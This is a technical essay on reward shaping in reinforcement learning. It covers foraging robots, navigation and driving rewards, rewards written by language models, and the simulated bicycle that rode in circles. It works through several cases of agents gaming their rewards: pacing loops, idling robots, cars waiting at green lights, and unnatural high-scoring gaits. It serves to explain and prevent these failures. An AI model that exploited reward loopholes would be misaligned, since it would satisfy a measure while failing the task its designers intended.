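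In the end, there was no statistically significant difference in performance between the teams trained with the two rewards, or between them and the best team that Balch had programmed by hand. In teams of eight, the robots with shaping rewards settled on a stable policy soonest. A reward for delivery alone can therefore be enough to learn a foraging task if the robots get enough practice, and the shaping rewards mainly saved time. Balch's robots practised in simulation, however. Real robots that run for 15 minutes may need shaping rewards to learn the task in that time.

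### What the designer already knew

The robots' task was easier than the word "foraging" suggests because Matarić had already built the behaviours, including homing. R_H rewards a robot with a puck for getting nearer home, which is exactly what homing does, so the reward nearly specifies the correct behaviour. R_I does much the same for dispersing. As in the experiment by Luciw and colleagues, the designer of the intermediate rewards already knew the solution.

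A designer who can write R_H could also write the rule "if you have a puck, go home". Matarić argues that learning is still useful because a robot that keeps learning can adapt when a pile of pucks runs out or a weak battery slows it down. That is plausible, but the trials tested only whether the robots could recover a policy she had already written down. They are good evidence that such rewards work despite noise and interference, but weaker evidence that they work for tasks in which nobody knows the policy in advance.

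### Could a robot earn progress rewards by pacing?

Suppose a robot with a puck steps towards home and then back. It earns p for the first move and loses q for the second. If p is larger than q, the robot gains p − q each time it repeats the two moves, so R_H contains a reward cycle like the one in the corridor.

Making q equal to p does not remove the problem, because R_H depends only on whether a move takes the robot towards or away from home, not on how much the distance changes. Suppose p = q = 1 and the robot travels 10 centimetres between updates. If it moves mostly sideways, so that each move brings it only 3 centimetres nearer home, then after ten moves it has earned 10 and is 30 centimetres closer. It can then move straight away from home for three moves, which loses 3 and returns it to its original distance. It has gained 7 overall, and by slanting left and right in turn it can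 repeat the loop indefinitely. A large enough q would stop this loop, but the robot could then approach home more gradually, down to the smallest change in distance that its sensors can detect.

Rewarding changes in distance removes the loophole, as it does in a grid world. If the robot gains k for each centimetre of progress and loses k for each centimetre back, the round earns 30k − 30k = 0. This is potential-based shaping, at least for a single robot and without a discount. The potential is −k times the total distance of all the pucks from home, which changes only when the robot carries one of them. Matarić tried both graded and fixed rewards, and she found that changing the weights of the event rewards and the two estimators did not make learning faster or more stable.

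Her account of the trials mentions no robot that paced, and the design made pacing unlikely. A robot chose among whole behaviours, so it could not home for two steps and then turn round. The running totals credited each reward only to the current behaviour, so a robot could not learn to accept a penalty now for a larger reward later, as deliberate pacing requires. The same loophole would be more dangerous for a Q-learner that controlled its own steps.

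A behaviour can build up a high running total simply by lasting longer. Suppose the robot gains p = 1 for each update in which it moves nearer home and loses q = 0.5 for each in which it moves farther away. A trip home that takes 20 updates earns 20 in progress rewards, plus the reward for delivery. A robot that wanders for 200 updates, half of them nearer home and half farther away, earns 100 − 50 = 50. If the delivery reward is below 30, wandering earns more. The rule for ending a behaviour that makes no progress limits this problem, and a large enough q would remove it in this example.

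Matarić printed the full table that one robot had learned with both estimators. Its top choice agrees with the correct policy in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception is when the robot carries a puck by day, away from home, with another robot near. It should go home, but wandering has a total of 100 and homing has 95. R_I may be the cause, since it rewards any increase in distance from the other robot, whether or not the movement helps with the puck, and even when the other robot is the one that leaves. But a difference of five points in one robot's table could also be chance.

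### A program as the trainer

Marco Colombetti and Marco Dorigo gave the designer's judgement a larger role. In *Robot shaping* (1994), they trained simulated and real robots with Alecsys, a system that learns if-then rules and uses a genetic algorithm to produce new ones from those that have worked. The rewards came from a trainer, a separate program that watched the robot and scored its behaviour step by step. *Incremental Robot Shaping* calls it the "Reinforcement Program" and argues that such scores are easier to produce than the correct outputs that supervised learning needs. The robots learned best when both their architecture and the order of training matched the structure of the behaviour, for instance when they learned simple responses before learning to coordinate them. Another article, by Colombetti and Dorigo (1994), deals with sequences in which the right action depends on what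 the robot has already done, so it needs internal state as well as current sensor readings. In this approach, the trainer's scores effectively define the task, and there is no separate base reward to correct the program if it misjudges a move. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) gave a Q-learner both a trainer's immediate rewards and a delayed reward for reaching the goal, to test whether the trainer's help made it converge faster.

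## Robot navigation with deep reinforcement learning

Matarić's robots had to rank 64 pairs of situation and behaviour, which fit easily in a table. A robot that steers by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so a table is no use. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which turns sensor readings into actions and can apply what it learned from one image to similar ones. Training takes millions of steps, nearly always in simulation. Designers still write the rewards by hand as short formulas, and the main component is still a reward for progress, as in Matarić's progress estimators.

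### The usual reward for reaching a point

In point-goal navigation, a robot starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and must reach a point whose relative position it knows, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. The usual reward combines a bonus for success, a reward for reducing the shortest-path distance to the goal, a small penalty for each step, and a penalty for collisions.

Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, used the first three. Their simulated robot had a depth camera and a sensor for its own position and heading. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. For each step it received

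r = (d − d′) − 0.01

where d and d′ are the lengths in metres of the shortest walkable path to the goal before and after the step. At the end of the episode it also received 2.5 × SPL. SPL stands for "success weighted by path length". It is zero if the robot fails to stop within 0.2 metres of the goal, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. A direct trip of 8 metres therefore earned 8 points for progress and 2.5 for success, less a few tenths in step costs.

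The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which repeatedly gathers experience with the current policy and adjusts the policy slightly. Wijmans and colleagues ran it on 64 graphics processors, completing 2.5 billion training steps in under three days. Their most efficient agent reached 99.7% of the goals in the validation set and 98.0% in the test set, in buildings it had never seen. They varied the training buildings, the network and the sensors but not the reward, so the results show that this reward is good enough for near-perfect navigation, but not how much the distance term contributed. The reward worked much less well with a colour camera and no position sensor, where SPL was still zero after 100 million steps and only 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

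With ideal sensors, the task is now mostly a test case. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) uses it as a controlled baseline within a much broader navigation system. Research has moved on to problems the 2019 experiments left out. In *RVN-Bench* (2026), Lee, Heo and colleagues point out that the Habitat Challenge, the competition DD-PPO had dominated, ignores collisions. They consider safe navigation in cluttered rooms unsolved. Errors in the robot's estimate of its position also still matter. In *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with such errors succeeded in 92.7% of single-target episodes, but only 85.4% were genuine successes. In the other successes, the agent stalled, declared the target found, and happened to be close enough to count.

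### Which terms change the task

Recent systems use the same reward terms with very different weights. Lee and colleagues add a collision penalty to the 2019 formula. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) and *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) both train a robot to cross dense crowds.

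| Reward | Reaching the goal | Each metre closer | Each step | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues | 2.5 × SPL | 1 | −0.01 | No penalty |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.1, episode ends |
| H2INT | 10 | 4 | −0.025 | −20 |
| Soualhi and colleagues, basic version | 10 | 1 | 0 | −10, episode ends |

The penalties for each step and each collision are meant to change the task, and they do so because they accumulate and never cancel. The designer chooses their sizes to reflect how much speed and safety matter, not to hint at how to solve the task. For instance, *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle.

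The distance term looks like potential-based shaping with Φ = −d, and without a discount its rewards telescope. But in practice it usually differs from the exact formula in two ways.

The first concerns the discount factor, γ. If d and d′ are the distances to the goal before and after a step, exact shaping gives a reward of d − γd′, whereas the usual term gives d − d′. The usual term is therefore exact shaping plus a penalty of (1 − γ)d′ on every step. Wijmans and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which makes the penalty 0.01 per metre of remaining distance. At 8 metres from the goal it is 0.08 per step, eight times the explicit step penalty in their formula, so their robot had a stronger incentive to finish quickly than the formula suggests.

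The second departure concerns how episodes end. The theorem requires a potential of zero in every final state, including a crash or a timeout. A robot that crashed 3 metres from the goal would therefore receive 3 points on crashing, which would bring its total shaping reward to the same value as in any other episode from the same starting point. Designers leave out this odd-looking reward, so the robot keeps its reward for the distance covered, and a failure near the goal scores better than one far away. That preference may be sensible, but it makes the distance term part of the task.

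H2INT departs further by giving its robot the distance reward only when it is at least 25 centimetres from the nearest person. When the robot is closer than that, it instead loses 10 points per metre of intrusion. Suppose it steps back 25 centimetres while 24 centimetres from someone, then steps forward again when it is at least 25 centimetres from everyone. It loses 0.1 points for the retreat and receives 1 for the advance, so after two step penalties it is back where it started with a net gain of 0.85. This is a reward cycle, although people who keep moving would make it hard to exploit.

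### Distance through a wall

Suppose a robot stands 1 metre from a long wall, the goal is directly opposite, 1 metre behind the wall, and the only doorway is 6 metres to the side. The straight-line distance to the goal is 2 metres, but the shortest path through the doorway is about 12.2 metres.

If the reward uses straight-line distance, the robot earns 1 point for moving up to the wall, where it is stuck. On the way to the doorway, its distance to the goal rises from 2 metres to 6.1, so it loses 4.1 points, and it earns 6.1 only after passing through. With steps of 25 centimetres, it takes about 24 steps to reach the doorway, and nearly all of them lose points. If the reward uses the length of the shortest path, moving up to the wall earns less than 0.1 points, and the trip to the doorway earns 6.1.

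As in a grid world, a shaping reward based on straight-line distance to the goal does not necessarily change the best policy, but it can make that policy hard to find. If a robot learns by trying small variations on its current behaviour, its reward will fall whenever it heads for the doorway, and it may learn to stay at the wall.

The robot in these tasks has no map from which to compute the shortest path, but the simulator does, and the reward is needed only during training. *X-NavDP* (2026) computes progress from the cost of the route found by A*, a standard path-planning algorithm. *Wanderland* (2025) uses the reduction in shortest-path distance to fine-tune navigation policies that other groups had released. Soualhi and colleagues use straight-line distance, which is adequate on an open floor where the only obstacles are people.

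### A robot that learns to stand still

A large collision penalty can teach a robot not to move at all. Suppose the goal is 8 metres away and the robot earns 1 point per metre of progress and 10 for arriving. Each step costs 0.01, the trip takes 100 steps, and the time limit is 500 steps. A collision costs 50 but doesn't end the episode. Let p be the chance of one collision on the way, and ignore discounting. Then

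going: 8 + 10 − 1 − 50p = 17 − 50p

standing still: −0.01 × 500 = −5

Moving and standing still earn the same expected reward when the probability of a collision, p, is 0.44. A robot that collides more often than that does better by standing still. An untrained robot in a cluttered room may well collide on most trips, and once it stops moving it gets no more practice at avoiding obstacles, so p doesn't fall. Standing still is a poor policy for a robot that could learn to move with p = 0.05 and earn 14.5, but a robot that learns in small steps may never reach that better policy.

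The distance reward shifts this threshold, and how far depends on whether the designer applies the potential exactly.

| Distance reward | Going | Standing still | Going is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 − 50p | −5 | 0.28 |
| Usual form | 17 − 50p | −5 | 0.44 |
| Exact potential, zero at the time limit | 17 − 50p | 3 | 0.28 |

Exact shaping gives both policies 8 points and leaves the threshold unchanged from the base reward. The usual form gives the 8 points only if the robot goes, which changes the task but in a way that helps the learner get started. Discounting lowers the threshold, because the collision comes before the goal and is therefore discounted less. With γ = 0.99 and the collision halfway to the goal, the threshold in the usual form drops to about 0.30.

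By choosing a reward that favours going at p = 0.43, the designer has in effect also accepted a robot that hits something on 43% of its trips. The penalty is too large for a robot that has just started learning, but it may be too small for a finished product. A penalty below 22 would make going worthwhile even for a robot certain to collide once, but a trained robot would then take more risks to save time.

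Designers often add separate safeguards against idling. In X-NavDP, collisions reduce the reward without ending the episode, as in the example. The reward also includes a term for immobility, and the episode ends once the robot has been immobile for 12 seconds. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), which trains simulated cars, penalizes low speed and ends the episode if the car stays slow. Ending the episode early is not enough by itself. In the example, a robot cut off after 50 idle steps loses 0.5 instead of 5, which makes idling more attractive unless the cut-off carries its own penalty.

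### Moving among people

A robot that avoids every collision can still make people uncomfortable by coming too close. The usual remedy is to penalize the robot for coming closer to a person than some comfortable distance. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists this penalty alongside rewards for arrival and penalties for collisions.

Soualhi and colleagues tested whether the form of the social term matters. They kept the success bonus, collision penalty and distance reward fixed and compared four options: no social term, one based on distance to people, one based on the speed at which robot and person approach each other, and their own. Their term surrounds each person with a field of discomfort that fades with distance. A number C measures how much the robot's surroundings overlap with these fields, and the robot receives −15 times the change in C at each step.

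They trained two existing navigation networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, with each reward for 10 million steps, three times over, in a simulator with 15 moving people. These are the averages in the corridor scenario, over 100 test episodes:

| Social term | AttnGraph: success | Collisions | Closest approach | MultiSoc: success | Collisions | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 27% | 0.16 m | 60% | 38% | 0.19 m |
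| Distance | 67% | 31% | 0.34 m | 66% | 33% | 0.35 m |
| Approach speed | 59% | 37% | 0.35 m | 77% | 19% | 0.61 m |
| Discomfort field | 74% | 23% | 0.67 m | 80% | 20% | 0.71 m |

With both networks, the discomfort field kept the robot farthest from people but made its paths somewhat longer. A training run took about 2.7 hours with this reward and 2 hours without it. Its effect on success was less consistent. In a second scenario, where people crossed a circle, success rose from 83% to 87% with AttnGraph but only from 88% to 89% with MultiSoc, which is well within the variation between runs. The results for the term based on approach speed show why a reward should be tested on more than one learner. In the corridor, this term lowered AttnGraph's success by 13 percentage points and raised MultiSoc's by 17.

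The change in behaviour is surprising at first, because a reward for changes in C is nearly potential-based. A robot that pushes through a group loses points on the way in and gets them back on the way out. With an exact potential, a perfect learner would keep no more distance from people than before. But Soualhi and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and rewarded plain differences, which leaves a penalty of 0.15C on every step, and they made no correction at the end of an episode. Their learners were also far from perfect, so the term may have led them to different policies of similar value. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Raising the term's weight too far reduced success, because the robot became too cautious to use narrow gaps.

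### Driving and the habit of trial and error

Designers of driving rewards face the same trade-offs but have more terms to balance. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and found flaws in almost all the published work on autonomous driving they checked. Only one of ten papers fully specified its learning problem, and all eight research groups that replied to their questions had designed their rewards by trial and error.

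*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes two dangers of repeatedly adjusting a reward until one learner performs well. The reward may be overfitted, so that it suits only that learner, or it may become an invalid task specification, which no longer ranks behaviours as the designer would.

Practitioners have been slow to change how they design rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the design of driving rewards still received too little attention, and the reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* adds up about a dozen terms, including 200 for reaching the goal and −500 for each collision. However, the tools for checking a reward have improved. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's preferences.

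*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on summed rewards. It started from Roach, a popular driving system whose reward adds up terms for the right speed, position and orientation, each computed from hand-written driving rules. Cars trained with this reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. A car standing at a red light has the right speed, so it collects the full speed reward on every step. Red phases in the simulator are long and green ones short, so a car that waited through a green light soon collected the full speed reward again.

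Their replacement pays only for progress along the route:

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors are 1 in normal driving and smaller while the car breaks a minor rule, such as a speed limit. A collision ends the episode, with T = 1. A route contains only 100 points, so the car cannot earn more by driving in loops. The small T also addresses the standing-still problem, because a car early in training that completes 2% of the route and then crashes still earns up to 1 point, while a parked car earns nothing.

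Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with each reward using PPO at two mini-batch sizes, the number of samples used for each network update. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with deductions for infractions.

| Reward | Score, mini-batch of 256 | Score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many summed terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

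The summed reward did better at the setting that Roach normally uses and collapsed at the other, where the cars learned not to drive on many routes. This is an example of overfitting a reward to a learner. With each reward at its better setting, the scores were 34 and 38, a small difference given the spread between runs. The simple reward's advantage came with scale, because larger mini-batches let the researchers run many more simulators at once. With 300 million samples, which took eight processors a week, the score reached 64. Route completion is itself a progress reward, given at every step, and it replaced a set of detailed instructions on how to drive, so the experiment is not evidence against progress rewards in general.

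### Rewards written by language models

A program can automate the trial and error of designing rewards. In Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a learner trains on each, and the model revises the best one after seeing the results. The first drafts vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows a round in which one model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

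Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, compared a hand-written reward for crowd navigation with rewards from three such methods: Eureka, a method called CARD, and their own. The network and the training procedure were the same throughout. These are the results with up to 20 people who could change their goals midway:

| Source of the reward | Success | Collisions | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
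|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

Eureka did worse than the human designers, and the other two did modestly better. All three automated rewards produced robots that spent far more time in the paths people were about to take, so some of the gain in success may have come from riskier driving. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper gives the hand-written reward a success rate of 84.3%. The hand-written reward was also a fixed formula, while the automated methods searched for rewards using feedback on the same measures shown in the table. A person with the same feedback and as many attempts might have improved the formula too.

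EvoNav's main advance is to reduce the computation needed to search for a reward. It first screens candidate rewards by checking whether they rank recorded trips sensibly, then trains small networks briefly, and only then trains full-sized ones. The search took 9.2 hours of processor time, compared with 36 for CARD.

EvoNav starts its search from a simple human-written reward that itself needs screening. As printed in the paper, this reward gives the robot twice its distance from its starting point, minus twice the length of its last step, so it doesn't measure progress towards the goal. A robot that stopped 6 metres from the start, in any direction, would get 12 points on every step, more than the 10 it would get for arriving.

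*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods, with equal training budgets, on simulated robots that walk, handle objects and assist patients. One method, REvolve, performed best on most groups of tasks, and the others were hard to tell apart. The researchers also switched on 30 design choices one at a time. Only four clearly helped, all simple ones, such as keeping the best version of a policy from each training run.

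Two of the researchers also watched the resulting behaviour. On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two controllers by hand to test whether the learners or the reward were at fault. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the learned policies, so the problem was the reward. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

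## Learning to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal

Unlike a wheeled robot, a bicycle falls over if nobody steers it. A learner that has to ride one to a destination must therefore learn both to balance and to navigate, and it can hardly practise navigating until it can stay upright for more than a few metres. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set a learner this task in a simulator at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. People now remember the work mostly for an early attempt in which the bicycle rode in circles.

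### The simulated bicycle

At each time step the learner receives the angle of the handlebars and how fast it is changing, along with the bicycle's angle from the vertical and that angle's velocity and acceleration. It then applies a torque of −2, 0 or +2 to the handlebars and shifts the rider's centre of mass 2 centimetres to either side or not at all, which gives nine possible actions. The simulator adds random noise to the shift, so the same action doesn't always have the same result.

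In a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) explains that the simulated rider can shift sideways because a cyclist at a good speed often turns by leaning slightly into the bend, without turning the handlebars. The simulated bicycle has a vertical front fork, which made the equations easier to derive but the bicycle harder to ride.

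The learner succeeds at balancing if it stays up for 1,000 seconds, in which time it rides 2.8 kilometres at about 10 kilometres an hour. *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2004) later used the same task to test a different learning method. In its simulator, the bicycle counted as fallen once it leaned more than π/15 radians (12 degrees). The simulator advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds, so a ride of 1,000 seconds takes 100,000 decisions, one for every 2.8 centimetres of road.

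### Balancing without any shaping

For balancing, the base reward is −1 when the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step, so the learner gets no reward for leaning less or steering the right way. Randløv's article describes why this makes learning hard. If the learner turns the handlebars slightly to the right and the bicycle falls, the learner cannot tell from a single number whether it should have turned them much further or not at all. The mistake may also have come several actions earlier.

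The learning rule was Sarsa(λ), which is Sarsa with eligibility traces. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Randløv on the same bicycle, gives the settings as α = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. A trace is multiplied by γλ, about 0.94, at every step, so it halves in about 11 steps and only about 0.2% remains after 100. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so a fall mainly corrects the Q-values for the last few tenths of a second. Later falls carry the correction further back, because the states just before a fall already have low values.

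This base reward is sparse by the usual definition, yet the learner managed without shaping because failure comes quickly. According to Martin, a bicycle whose rider applies no torque and never shifts their weight falls after 1.74 seconds on average, or about 5 metres. A beginner cannot avoid falling and so gets new information every few seconds, whereas in the corridor the only informative event was success, which a beginner almost never reaches.

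In one run shown in Randløv's Danish article, none of the first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres. The same learner could later ride 30 to 40 metres. On average, 40 learners fell about 500 times before they could ride for 1,000 seconds. Randløv points out that the trainer doesn't need to know the right action in any situation, and only has to specify which states are good and which are bad. For balancing, it was enough to specify that falling over was bad.

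### A reward 357 seconds away

In the second task the learner must also ride to a goal 1 kilometre from the start. Randløv and Alstrøm used two networks, one to keep the bicycle upright and one to steer it towards the goal. The natural base reward would keep the penalty for falling and add a reward for arriving, but the reward for arriving would teach the learner almost nothing, for two reasons.

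One is the familiar problem of finding the goal at all. If the goal is a disc with a radius of 10 metres, a rider who balances perfectly and holds a randomly chosen direction will hit it about once in 314 rides. A learner trained only to stay up has no incentive to hold a direction, so it will probably need many more rides.

The discount factor is a more serious obstacle, because it would remain even if somebody showed the learner the way. A straight ride of 1 kilometre takes 357 seconds, or about 35,700 steps. With γ = 0.99, the weights on later rewards are:

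| Time until the reward | Steps | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 0.37 |
| 5 seconds | 500 | 0.007 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | About 10⁻²⁶ |
| 357 seconds | 35,714 | About 10⁻¹⁵⁶ |

Computers normally store decimal numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding 10⁻¹⁵⁶ to a Q-value of −0.01 still gives −0.01. The step length hardly matters, since even with steps of a tenth of a second, the goal reward's weight at the start would be below 10⁻¹⁵. For the reward at the goal to keep a weight of 0.37 at the start, γ would have to be about 0.99997.

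A discount this steep does not harm balancing, because the consequences of a mistake arrive within a second or two. For riding to the goal, however, it makes all policies that stay upright practically equal in value at the start, whether they lead to the goal or away from it. The reward for heading towards the goal therefore in effect defines the riding task, and any flaw in it is a flaw in the task. Without it, the learner would have nothing to do but balance, whereas removing the shaping reward in a grid world leaves the task the same and only makes the search longer.

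### The bicycle that rode in circles

In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm report that they first rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle then drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, which they say was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

A simple formula of this one-sided kind shows how much circling could earn. Let d and d′ be the distances to the goal in metres before and after a step, and let k be the reward for each metre of approach:

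F = k × (d − d′) if the bicycle has come nearer, 0 otherwise

A circle with a radius of 20 metres is 126 metres round, and a lap takes 45 seconds. Since the goal is far away, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to it during one half of the lap and 40 metres farther away during the other. It receives a reward of 40k for approaching and no penalty for moving away, so each lap is a reward cycle worth 40k. The table compares this with riding straight to the goal, taking k = 1.

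| Ride | Time | Reward, retreat ignored | Reward, retreat counted as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 357 s | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Circling for as long as the straight ride takes | 357 s | 318 | About 0 |
| Circling for 1,000 seconds | 1,000 s | 891 | About 0 |
| Circling for 25 laps | 1,122 s | 1,000 | 0 |
| Circling for an hour | 3,600 s | 3,209 | About 0 |

Whatever the circle's size, the straight ride earns π times as much per second as circling, because a lap of radius R is 2πR long but includes only 2R of progress towards the goal. At a radius of 50 metres, ten laps earn 1,000 points and take the same 1,122 seconds.

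Circling therefore earns more total reward than riding straight to the goal only if rides can last longer than about 19 minutes and late rewards count as much as early ones. A limit of 1,000 seconds would be too short. With γ = 0.99, the extra laps are worth almost nothing at the start, and the straight ride is much better. In the corridor, pacing was worthwhile even with this discount because the next bonus was only two steps away, whereas the bicycle first has to spend 22 seconds riding away from the goal. If the reward had roughly this form, the circling bicycle had learned a policy that earned about a third as much per second as the best one.

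### What counting retreat changes

The fix from the corridor also works here. If the penalty for riding away from the goal equals the reward for riding the same distance toward it, the shaping rewards over a lap sum to zero. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping.

It isn't enough for the reward to be negative at some headings. Suppose a designer rewards the direction of travel and not the change in distance. Let θ be the angle in radians between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, and let the reward at each step be

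F = c(4 − θ²)

The reward c(4 − θ²), where θ is the angle in radians between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, is positive for headings within 115 degrees of the goal and negative beyond that, so it penalizes riding away. But its average over a full turn is c(4 − π²/3), or about 0.71c per step, so the bicycle can again accumulate reward by riding in circles. Riding straight towards the goal earns more, at 4c per step. With a reward of c cos θ, circling gains nothing, because cos θ averages zero over a full turn. This reward is also almost exactly proportional to the decrease in distance to the goal, since a bicycle moving at speed v approaches a distant goal at a rate of v cos θ.

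Penalising retreat also gives the learner feedback as soon as the bicycle begins to turn back towards the goal, because the penalty starts to shrink. Under the one-sided formula, a bicycle facing directly away from the goal earns 0 and still earns 0 when it begins to turn. On a circle of 20 metres its heading changes by 8 degrees per second, so it must turn for 11 seconds before it earns anything, and by then the discount has reduced the reward to about one hundred-thousandth of its size.

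### Why circles come easily to a bicycle

Riding in a circle takes very little lean. In a steady turn, the lean angle φ depends on the speed v, the radius R and the acceleration due to gravity g (9.8 metres per second squared):

tan φ = v² / (gR)

At 2.8 metres per second, riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres requires a lean of 2.3 degrees, and a radius of 50 metres requires 0.9 degrees. The bicycle falls only beyond 12 degrees, so a learner trained only to stay up gains nothing by riding upright instead of with a slight permanent lean. It may well have been riding in circles before the heading reward had any influence. If so, the circling was a habit from learning to balance that the reward failed to break, rather than a trick the learner discovered.

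The collection *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes the bicycle as riding in "tiny circles" near the start, but the original circles were 40 to 100 metres across. By the same formula, and ignoring the rider's shifts, the bicycle at this speed could not hold a radius below about 3.8 metres without leaning past 12 degrees.

The discount helps to explain why a learner might keep circling. If a bicycle facing the goal rides straight on, the discounted sum of its approach rewards is 2.8k. If it continues round a circle of 20 metres, the sum is 2.75k, about 2% less, because it will still be facing roughly the right way for the next couple of seconds. For a circle of 50 metres the difference is 0.3%. Over a whole lap the circling bicycle loses two thirds of the possible reward, but the learner compares individual actions rather than whole laps. The discounted returns of those actions are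 nearly equal, and noise and exploration keep disturbing the Q-values it uses to compare them.

The choice matters most when the goal is directly to one side. Turning towards it at 8 degrees per second is then worth about 14% of the expected return of a bicycle facing the goal. This signal is clearer but still small. These figures come from the simple distance formula and show only that such a learner would lose little by circling at any given moment. Confirming the explanation would require training the same learner with different discount factors.

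### Choosing the size of the heading reward

The designer must also choose k, which sets the size of the heading reward relative to the penalty of 1 for falling. If the reward is negative for moving away from the goal, as the fix requires, a bicycle riding directly away loses 0.028k at each step. The discounted total of these losses is about 2.8k, because turning round takes 22 seconds, too long to reduce the total much. Falling over ends the episode, so if k is above 0.36, the bicycle loses less by falling at once than by riding on.

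At k = 1, the rate in *DD-PPO*, a rider facing the wrong way would learn to fall on purpose. The heading reward at each step must stay below about one hundredth of the penalty for a fall to prevent this.

A very small reward, by contrast, can leave the learner riding in circles. With k = 0.01, riding straight towards the goal is worth 0.028, which is only about 0.0005 more than continuing round a 20-metre circle. An extra 0.05% risk of falling cancels that advantage, so a learner that finds it even slightly harder to balance while straightening up should keep circling. Raising k to its limit of 0.36 increases the advantage, but it stays below 0.02, so an extra 2% risk of falling would still cancel it.

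Exact potential-based shaping would not solve the problem. With a potential of −kd and γ = 0.99, the reward for a step is

F = k(d − d′) + 0.01kd′

At 1 kilometre from the goal, the first term is at most 0.028k and the second is about 10k, so the learner would have to detect a steering signal that makes up less than 0.3% of each reward. It would also receive 1,000k for falling at that distance, because the potential of a final state must be zero. These rewards cancel over a whole ride and so preserve the best policy of the base task, but in that task the reward for arriving at the goal is discounted to 10⁻¹⁵⁶ of its value. A shaping reward that doesn't change the task therefore gives the learner no lasting reason to head for the goal. The designer has to change the task, either by using a larger γ or by rewarding progress for its own sake.

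### How long the learners took

The published learning times differ by a factor of more than three for what seems to be the same skill.

| Account | What the learner had to do | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Randløv's Danish article | Balance for 1,000 seconds | About 500 episodes |
| Randløv's paper on macro-actions | Balance for 1,000 seconds | Roughly 1,000 to 2,500, presumably episodes |
| Martin, on Randløv's learner | Ride stably | 1,700 episodes |
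| Martin, on Randløv's learner | Reach the goal for the first time | 4,200 episodes |

The range in the second row is an inference. Randløv tested whether a learner does better if it also learns habits of following one action with another, and plotted the average learning time over 200 runs for each strength of habit. The plot's scale runs from 500 to 2,500, and the habits roughly halved the learning time, so a learner without them must have needed about 1,000 or more.

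Martin takes his figures from a paper that Randløv published in 2000, and his 1,700 episodes fall well within this range, so the low figure of 500 may be the unusual one. The learner in the Danish article was a neural network, while the one in the paper on macro-actions used a table, and the two may learn at different speeds. "Ride stably" may also be a different test from staying up for 1,000 seconds.

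Another possibility is that a learner that must also find a goal takes longer to learn to balance. Randløv notes in the paper on macro-actions that the goal's position doesn't matter to a rider who is about to fall, and might even distract the learner. If Martin's 1,700 episodes come from learners that practised both skills together and the 500 from learners that only balanced, distraction could account for the gap. A difference between the learning methods could also account for it, and the figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

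None of these accounts compares learners with and without a heading reward on the ride to the goal, so they don't show how much the reward sped up learning. The trials with grid worlds and foraging robots did measure this effect. The discount calculation suggests that a learner without the heading reward would reach the goal only by luck.

Even with shaping, the ride improved slowly. After the learners could ride stably, they needed another 2,500 episodes to reach the goal for the first time. According to Martin, they then tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 kilometres to reach a place 1 kilometre away. That is 42 minutes of riding instead of 6, so these episodes could run well past the 1,000 seconds that counted as success in balancing.

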